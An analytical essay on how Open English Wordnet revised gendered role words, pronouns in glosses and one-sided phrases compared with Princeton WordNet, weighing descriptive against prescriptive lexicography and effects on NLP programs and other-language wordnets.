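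The objection to alternating pronouns is strongest for human readers, who look up one word at a time. A program that learns from every gloss at once would be trained on an even mixture of "he" and "she". But a program that compares one gloss with one sentence would still process a "he" or "she" that has nothing to do with the word's meaning.

After a discussion with the project's community on GitHub, the editors chose "they" for most glosses. English speakers have used "they" for a single person for centuries, and most style guides now accept it. For the eight words whose gender was unclear, such as "pope", the editors reworded the glosses to avoid a pronoun.

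The revisers seem to have applied the policy a little too widely. The gloss for "valet" used to describe a manservant who attends "his employer", and it now has "their employer". A manservant is a man, so "his" was accurate, and the change is harmless but doesn't correct a bias.

### Did women's definitions get longer?

The average gloss for a female role grew from 8.08 words in Princeton WordNet 3.1 to 8.67 in the 2024 edition of Open English Wordnet. The averages for male and neutral roles are now 9.52 and 9.53 words, almost the same as before. The gap between female and male roles therefore shrank from about 1.5 words to 0.85.

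It is hard to tell how much of this change came from better definitions, because the older average covers 324 female synsets and the newer one covers 601. If the editors had left all 324 old glosses alone, the 277 additional ones would need to average only 9.4 words to produce the same result. The release notes list a change that lengthened "overly short female definitions", so some old glosses improved. Comparing the same 324 synsets before and after the revision would show how many improved.

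### Words that resist sorting

"Actor" once meant only men, and McCrae and colleagues note that calling a woman an actor would have been offensive. Some people now find "actress" offensive, and Dictionary.com's page *Actress* calls it old-fashioned. A synset has no field for dates, so the editors had to choose one period's usage. They generally treat words ending in "-er" or "-or" as gender-neutral.

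This leaves "actress" as a special case of "actor", with no equivalent for men. McCrae and colleagues say cases like this are why the 2024 edition still has more female role synsets (601) than male ones (585).

"Master" also ends in "-er", but it doesn't fit the rule, because a spymaster can be a woman while dictionaries define a schoolmaster as a man. The editors therefore decided on each compound separately, and the release notes describe "master" as male only in some senses.

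The new treatment of "alumnus" is more doubtful. According to a language guide from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, the Latin word is masculine, but "alumni" is perfectly suitable for both men and women in present-day English. Programs usually reduce a plural to its singular before looking it up. A program that turns "alumni" into "alumnus" would now find a synset for men, even if the sentence is about all of a university's former students. The old synset had a neutral definition.

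"Hodman" still has no female form because the editors added only words with documented use. The rule keeps invented words out of the database. But trades that long excluded women produced few words for them, so the rule also leaves those trades without female entries.

Phrases such as "slovenly woman" had no male counterpart. McCrae and colleagues removed most of these phrases, mainly because their meaning follows from the individual words, which a program can look up separately. Adding "slovenly man" to balance the list would also have extended a prejudice about women to men.

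That argument is sound for the phrase, but the editors oddly deleted the synset's mildest name and kept the insults. Open English Wordnet still has the synset, with the gloss "a dirty untidy woman" and the lemmas "slattern", "slut" and "trollop". A dictionary has good reason to list these words because they are established, so the double standard is partly in English itself and will appear in any accurate record of the language.

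The editors removed "slovenly woman", but according to Ecosyste.ms, the next numbered change added "honest man" to match "honest woman". The editors therefore judged case by case whether to add a counterpart to a one-sided phrase or remove it.

In some corrections, the editors made words less male-specific, removing a link from "boss" to "man" and making "burgher" gender-neutral. These changes matter because editors trying to label every gendered word could easily label too many words as gendered.

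### What the current release still contains

Open English Wordnet still lists the three generic senses of "man", and one of them has moved up. The sense for any human being now comes second, after the adult male, and the armed-forces sense has dropped to last. The editors may not have intended this, since moving a sense to a new synset could have sent it to the end of the list. Still, a program that gives earlier senses more weight will now give more weight to the generic sense than to the military one.

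The first example sentence for "woman" is "the woman kept house while the man hunted", whereas the example for "man" is about passengers on a bus. The study of pronouns covered definitions but not the separate example sentences, so it could not have found stereotypes like this one.

The glosses of "male" and "female" matter more than most, because every gendered role word is below one of them in the hierarchy. Open English Wordnet defines a female as "a person who belongs to the sex that can have babies" and a male as a person who belongs to the sex that cannot. This reverses the usual male default, since it defines the male by what he lacks.

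Both definitions refer to a sex, not to an individual's abilities, so they still cover a woman who cannot have children. They fit poorly with words that people choose by gender identity. A trans man in the police may call himself a policeman, but the chain of broader terms above *policeman* leads to a definition based on childbearing. Dictionary.com's entry for *male* starts with gender identity and mentions sperm cells in a separate biological sense.

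McCrae and colleagues acknowledge that treating gender as binary excludes many non-binary people. There are two noun categories, "male" and "female", which are each other's antonyms, while the adjective "male" also has "androgynous" as an antonym.

Therefore, only the neutral title in Open English Wordnet fits a non-binary police officer, and that title also applies to anyone whose gender the speaker doesn't mention.

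### Should a dictionary record usage or change it?

Campaigns against sexist dictionary entries go back at least to the 1980s. The MetaFilter forum post *#IAmNotABitch #SexistDictionary* describes a petition that Maria Beatrice Giovanardi started after she found "hussy", "wench" and "filly" among the synonyms for "woman" in online dictionaries. The worst synonyms she found for "man" were "geezer" and "dude". Oxford University Press replied that it took the points seriously and was considering an update.

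The best argument for recording usage is that people consult a dictionary to understand what others have written, so they need the meanings writers intended, including those an editor dislikes. Collins, on Dictionary.com's page for *serviceman*, defines the word as "a person who serves in the armed services of a country" and gives "servicewoman" as the feminine form. Open English Wordnet has abandoned this uneven arrangement, but many older texts follow it. A reader who knows only the new definition will take "servicemen" in such a text to exclude women who were there.

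This also affects McCrae and colleagues' aim of not "forcing a sense to be disambiguated to a male synset" when the person is clearly female. The neutral synset in Open English Wordnet now contains only "police officer" and "officer". If an old newspaper calls a woman a "policeman", a program can only choose the male synset, whereas the old entry would have given the right answer.

People who want dictionaries to help change usage can reply that editors always make choices when they record it. The lexicographer who illustrated "woman" with a sentence about keeping house could have chosen from countless others. Readers also treat a dictionary as an authority on correct English, so an entry influences the usage that later editors will record, and programs that copy the entry spread that influence further. If editors have to choose and their choices have these effects, they have good reason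 to choose fairly.

The two sides are closer than they may appear. Giovanardi's campaign did not ask Oxford to remove every derogatory term. McCrae and colleagues accept both roles and want the database to reflect society's biases without adding to them. Much of their revision can be justified without a theory of social change. For example, linking "actress" to "woman" and removing "himself" from the definition of a researcher make the database more accurate.

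Making "policeman" exclusively male is harder to justify as a record of usage. McCrae and colleagues describe using corpora to check whether a word exists, but they report no count of how often writers use "policeman" for women. Two senses would satisfy both sides better, one for a male officer and another for any officer, with the second labeled as dated. The database already treats "man" roughly this way, though without the label.

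### Older programs and older annotations

The project's download page still offers the new data in the old Princeton format, so existing programs can open it, but they may misinterpret it. The military sense of "man" appears to have kept its old sense identifier when it moved to the synset for men, while the old synset number stayed with the neutral category. If an annotator tagged "man" in a sentence about a soldier before the revision, a program that looks up the sense identifier will now classify the soldier as male, but one that looks up the synset number will classify the soldier as neutral.

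Many users will not meet this problem because they haven't changed versions. A developer explained on GitHub that a set of multilingual files works only with the synset numbers of WordNet 3.0, so people who need those files have to stay with that version. They still have the old "serviceman". Other users have switched to a newer version. Agile Tortoise's *Terminology Release Notes* show that the dictionary app Terminology now uses the 2025+ edition.

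McCrae and colleagues counted links and compared the lengths of glosses in the database, but they did not test the programs that use it. Both figures improved partly because the editors had set out to improve them. A program's output could improve or get worse, just as similarity scores can rise or fall when "policeman" gains a link. A direct test of whether users benefit would run one program with the 2023 and 2024 editions and compare its errors on sentences about women and men in the same jobs, including older sentences that use masculine generics.

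### Wordnets in other languages

McCrae and colleagues plan to add their new concepts to the interlingual index that connects wordnets, which should help languages that require a gender for most role words. The German "Polizist" could then connect to the French "policier" through "policeman", and "Polizistin" to "policière" through "policewoman". With the old English synsets, the two male words could connect only through a concept that covered police officers of any gender.

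This work is incomplete. The current entry for the male "serviceman" synset has no number in the index, so the index can't yet link it to other wordnets.

The German example is also ambiguous, because "Polizist" can mean either a male officer or, as a masculine generic, any officer. If German editors link it only to "policeman", they lose the generic meaning, but if they also link it to "police officer", they restore the ambiguity that the English editors removed. Giving "Polizist" two senses would represent the language better, for the same reason that two senses would suit the English "policeman".

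The rule about documented words also makes it harder to represent distinctions in other languages. German has "Bäcker" and "Bäckerin" for male and female bakers, but English has only "baker" in ordinary use. The editors therefore have no reason to create separate English synsets, and the German pair has to share one concept. The index could distinguish such pairs only by including concepts from other languages.

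Existing links to English concepts don't always match, even for basic words. DanNet links the Danish "mand" ("man") to the English concept "male", whose definition refers to the sex that cannot have babies. A wordnet that uses an English concept also adopts the English editors' choices about what that concept covers.

The pronoun policy transfers least well to other languages. Finnish doesn't need it, because "hän" already refers to people of any gender. Spanish has a recent gender-neutral pronoun, "elle", but few people use it, so editors of a Spanish wordnet would probably have to reword their definitions without pronouns.
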